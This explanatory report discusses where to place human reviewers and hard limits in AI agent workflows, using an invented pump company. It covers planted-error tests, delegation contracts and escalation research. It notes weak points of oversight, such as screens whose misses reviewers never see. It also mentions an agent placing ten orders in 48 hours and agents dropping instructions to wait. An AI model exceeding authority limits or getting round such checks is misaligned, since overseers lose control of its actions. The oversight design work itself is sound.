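Comparing hand-offs by average loss can give a rare disaster the same weight as a frequent nuisance. A 1 percent chance of losing $40,000 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $4 million both average $400 per item. A company with $2 million in the bank can survive several $40,000 losses but not a single $4 million loss, so it needs a fixed limit on losses of that size, regardless of the average.

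Errors also come in batches. An error rate of 1 percent could mean that two of 200 orders are wrong every day, or that all 200 are wrong one day in a hundred because somebody changed the order form. A reviewer can't read all 200, but if she catches the first few errors she can stop the rest, so she is more useful than the item-by-item calculation implies. That advantage shrinks if she relies on the same record as the agents and makes the same mistake.

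Companies tend to count only their own losses. Suppose a misread delivery date costs the pump company $5,000 and the customer $50,000. With the rates above, the company would pay up to $25 for a check, although a check is worth up to $275 when the customer's loss is included.

The formula counts the reviewer's hours purely as a cost, although she also learns about customers and the factory from what she reads. But she will sometimes stop a correct order. If she holds 2 percent of the correct ones, and each hold costs $100 in delay and annoyance, that adds about $2 to the cost of every review. For the $500 error, this uses up most of the $2.50.

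The biggest practical difficulty is that companies rarely know the error rate or how much a reviewer improves the chance of catching an error. If the error rate is between 0.2 and 3 percent, and the reviewer adds between 20 and 60 percentage points to the chance of catching an error, then checking an item with $40,000 at stake is worth between $16 and $720. It seems sensible to keep the reviewer while the company learns the rates, because it can remove her next quarter but may not be able to return parts ordered by mistake.

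### Planted errors and parallel running

A planted-error test measures how much a reviewer catches. It could work like this:

1. Copy past cases and alter the records in ways that agents are known to get wrong, for example by dropping a condition.
2. Mix the altered records into the reviewer's normal queue. She should know that the company runs such tests, but not which records are false.
3. Block the planted records from taking effect, so that nobody buys parts for them.
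4. Run the same records through a test copy of the relay without her, and count how many the later checks catch.

Her added chance of catching an error is the difference between the two catch rates. If she catches 25 of 50 planted errors and the later checks catch none, the estimate is 50 percent, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. With 200 planted errors, the margin would be about 7 points.

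The test also gives a rough error rate. Suppose she finds six real errors among 1,200 genuine records during the same weeks. If she catches real errors as often as planted ones, the records contained about 12, or 1 percent. Real errors may well be harder to spot, because the planted ones are limited to mistakes somebody thought of.

Many companies use an easier measure, which is how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the voluntary framework mentioned earlier from the Singapore government agency IMDA, suggests tracking this rate and how long reviewers take, since a low rate may mean that they approve everything. One manager told ITPro that approving 99 percent of proposals probably indicates a rubber stamp, though a perfect reviewer would also approve 99 percent if the agent were right 99 percent of the time. Companies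 can distinguish the two by planting errors and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

Parallel running measures how often the agents and the people are wrong. For a few weeks, both process the same original messages separately, but only the people's results take effect. Someone investigates every difference, if necessary by calling the customer. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing agents with a suitable baseline, and for a relay the natural baseline is the staff who used to run it.

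Detecting rare errors takes a lot of parallel running. If 300 comparisons turn up no agent error, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent, because an agent with that rate would make no errors in 300 comparisons about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, the company would need about 3,000 comparisons without an error, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each. Comparisons will not reveal a misreading that people and agents share, and a month of parallel running may include only one or two very large orders.

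The org-chart experiment, in which managers caught about 41 percent of planted errors, shows that testing reviewers with planted errors is feasible. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether companies that run such tests, or have people and agents do the same work in parallel, make better decisions about where to put reviewers.

### Where to put a person at the pump company

Suppose 5 percent of recorded orders for more than a month's sales are not really orders, and each such mistake costs $300,000. The table compares the places where a single reviewer could check one of these large orders. All the figures are invented.

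| Place | What she sees | What she can still reverse | Added chance | Loss averted | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The customer's email and the draft record | Everything, by editing one field | 80% | $300,000 | $12,000 |
| Purchase commitment | The parts order, forecast and sales record, which all agree | Everything, since the company has bought nothing yet | 10% | $300,000 | $1,500 |
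| Purchase commitment, with the email attached | The same records and the customer's "if" | Everything | 80% | $300,000 | $12,000 |
| Executive report | One line in a summary | Whatever the supplier agrees to cancel | 10% | $90,000 | $450 |

Each of these checks is worth more than an hour of somebody's time on its own, but adding one makes the others worth less, so the rule doesn't necessarily justify a person at all of them. If a reviewer at intake catches 80 percent of the false orders, only about 1 percent of the large orders that reach the executives are false, and a check there is worth about $90. It is worth even less if the executive would miss the same cases as the first reviewer.

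Intake and the purchase commitment look equally good in the table, provided the buyer gets the email, but the purchase commitment is probably the better place for this company to keep a person. A person there can also catch errors that enter after intake, such as a forecast that counts a genuine order twice. The purchase commitment is also the last point at which stopping the order costs almost nothing. At intake, a rule would have to pick out the large orders from 200 messages a day, using the quantity the sales agent recorded. If the agent wrote 400 instead of 4,000, the rule would not send the order to anyone.

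She protects the regular customers only if the production agent also waits for her decision before it reserves capacity. For ordinary orders, the company doesn't need a person at either point. If the agent misreads one order in 1,000 and each mistake costs $500, a human check that adds a 50 percent chance of catching the mistake is worth 25 cents per order. Comparing the orders with signed purchase orders overnight costs far less.

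Organizations often keep a person in hand-offs where a mistake would be hard to undo. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* recommends delegating tasks that are bounded, observable, reversible and open to objective checks, and keeping irreversible financial transactions with people. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. An agent handles the safest 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits some of them every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

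The weak point of any such scheme is how it sorts requests. The Dayos agent reads each request and judges how urgent and complex it is, so it might treat a risky request that looks like a password reset as if it were one. The false pump order also looked ordinary.

### Authority limits

Once the company knows where it wants a person, it has to make sure the agents stop there. Holmström (2026), in *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier*, proposes that companies write a "delegation contract" for each workflow. This is an internal record, not a legal agreement, and it sets out what an agent may do, on what evidence, and who can withdraw its authority. The idea behind it is that an agent's ability to do something well is not yet a reason to let it act. Holmström's example is a billing agent that may tell customers the status of an invoice but may never waive a fee. A version for the pump company's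 purchasing agent could look like this:

| Term | Entry |
|---|---|
| May do | Ask suppliers for prices; buy parts for up to $20,000 per order and $60,000 per week |
| May not do | Change a supplier's bank details; agree to a purchase above the limits |
| Evidence needed | A signed customer order, or stock below the reorder level, with a link to the original document |
| Must stop if | Documents disagree; the customer's message contains a condition; one customer's orders exceed a month's sales |
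| Owner | Head of purchasing, with a named deputy; either can suspend the agent |
| Review again after | A change of model, instructions or order form; an incident; a shift in how often people overrule the agent |

The weekly limit matters as much as the limit per order. The agent that ran the café in Stockholm placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, and each might have stayed within a per-order limit.

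Software should enforce the limits. IMDA advises companies to block a forbidden action in the system itself instead of telling the agent not to take it. This makes sense because agents often lost an instruction to wait when software summarized their history. One of IMDA's cases is Terminal 3, a data privacy company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, and the hardware blocks anything outside the authorized terms. A limit like this works even when nobody has noticed an error, but it doesn't stop errors below the ceiling.

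### Stopping conditions

Letting the agent ask for help whenever it is unsure would be simpler. In theory, an agent should ask a person whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75 percent. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how well this approach works by giving eight models decisions from real data, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, and telling them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in each kind of case.

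Some models preferred to act even when the stated accuracy was only a little above 50 percent, while others usually asked for help at 90 percent. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious. When they weren't given an accuracy figure, the models overestimated their own accuracy in about two-thirds of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini's estimates were close on average, but they were up to 38 points too low for some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high for some online comments.

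Telling GPT-5-mini the costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct choices between acting and asking from 65 to 87 percent. Special training brought a small model to almost 100 percent, but only when it was told the accuracy, which a company often doesn't know. Newer models now exist. The theory also assumes that asking a person always prevents the loss, which is optimistic if the reviewer catches half the errors.

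Stopping conditions should therefore rest on facts that ordinary software can check, such as a missing signature or a quantity above a limit. The agent's own doubts should be an extra reason to stop. Standing permissions also need exceptions. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's cases, can require fresh approval for a suspicious command even if the user has already approved that type of command. IMDA also recommends that agents hold an action by default when they can't reach the person who has to approve it.

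Every stopping condition also determines which work the reviewer never reads. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyzes a similar arrangement, where a cheap automatic screen decides which work goes to a more expensive AI reviewer. The screen saves money if it costs less than the reviews it avoids, but the reviewer never sees the errors it misses. If the pump company's conditions pick out 80 percent of the false orders and the buyer recognizes half of those, together they catch 40 percent of the false orders.

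When an agent stops for a person's decision, its message should make that decision easy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists what the message should cover, including who decides, what is at stake, the evidence, the options, why the software can't decide, what is on hold, and what will restart it. The guide also recommends asking for the reviewer's own judgment before showing her the agent's recommendation. The buyer would read the customer's email and say whether it is an order before learning that the agent had classified it as one.

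### An owner and a record of sources

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises companies to give a workflow's owner the power to stop it before making her accountable for it. They should also measure how long it takes to stop the workflow. If the pump company handles 200 orders in an eight-hour day and needs two hours to stop its agents, another 50 orders will go through after she decides to stop them. She also needs a fallback, which is one reason to practice manual operation.

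The record should link each claim to the original document it came from. For the pumps, it could read: "4,000 pumps; customer's email, second sentence; depends on winning a tender; not confirmed by phone." A link to another agent's record should not count, since the forecast could then cite the sales record and the parts order could cite the forecast, without either linking to the email. The last part of the entry shows the buyer what nobody has checked yet. With such a record, she can review the order in a minute or two and is more likely to catch an error.

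### How well the frameworks have held up

There is little evidence that any of these frameworks reduces losses. IMDA revised its framework after feedback from more than 60 companies, but the case studies mostly describe what companies set up. Dayos reports that replacing its old ticketing software saved $121,000 a year in license fees, but the case study gives no error rate for the agent or its reviewers. Holmström bases the argument for delegation contracts on earlier research and illustrates them with the billing example, but does not test them in a company. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there were no established standards or mature practices for governing groups of agents.

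Some parts of the framework have better support than the framework as a whole. The earlier experiments on permission checks and on blocking messages both favor hard limits over warnings. To test a complete framework properly, a large company with many regional sales offices could randomly assign similar workflows to run with or without it, then compare losses, delays and staff time over a year.

### Does a person bring back the delay?

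Companies have agents relay messages largely to save time, so putting people back may seem to defeat the purpose. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* mentions the laws that once required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every car. A clerk who had to approve every message between the pump company's agents would similarly slow them down.

Keeping a person at one well-chosen hand-off causes much less delay than the old relay did. Suppose the relay's five hand-offs took half a day each, adding two and a half days to an order. If the company now holds only 4 of its 200 daily orders, for three hours each, the average delay is 3.6 minutes per order. The customers for those four orders wait three hours longer, but the parts for their pumps take weeks to arrive. While an order is held, the agents can continue with anything reversible, such as asking suppliers for prices.

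Uncaught errors cause their own delays. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that either does tasks by hand or reviews AI drafts. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, plus a long repair in the 15 percent of cases where an error gets through, for an average of 51 minutes. But each long repair holds up every task behind it. By their formula, if tasks arrive often enough to keep the team busy half the time by hand, the average wait before work on a task starts is 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI. If tasks arrive often enough to keep the team busy 90 percent of the time by hand, AI cuts the wait from about five hours to about three.

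The model also shows why review tends to fail when a company most needs it. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so a busy reviewer has good reason to check only the riskiest. In one numerical example, as risky drafts became more common, the level of risk at which checking was worthwhile rose from 11 to 33 percent. These results are theoretical and use invented inputs, but they suggest that the pump company should free up its buyer's time at the end of a quarter, when large and doubtful orders are likely to arrive together.

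The objection to keeping a person is right for some hand-offs. If a hospital's pump breaks down at night, the company could let an agent ship up to $2,000 worth of spare parts immediately without approval. If the agent gets 1 percent of orders wrong and a person's review raises the chance of catching an error by 50 percentage points, the review would save at most $10 per order on average, and the hospital might have to wait until morning for its parts.
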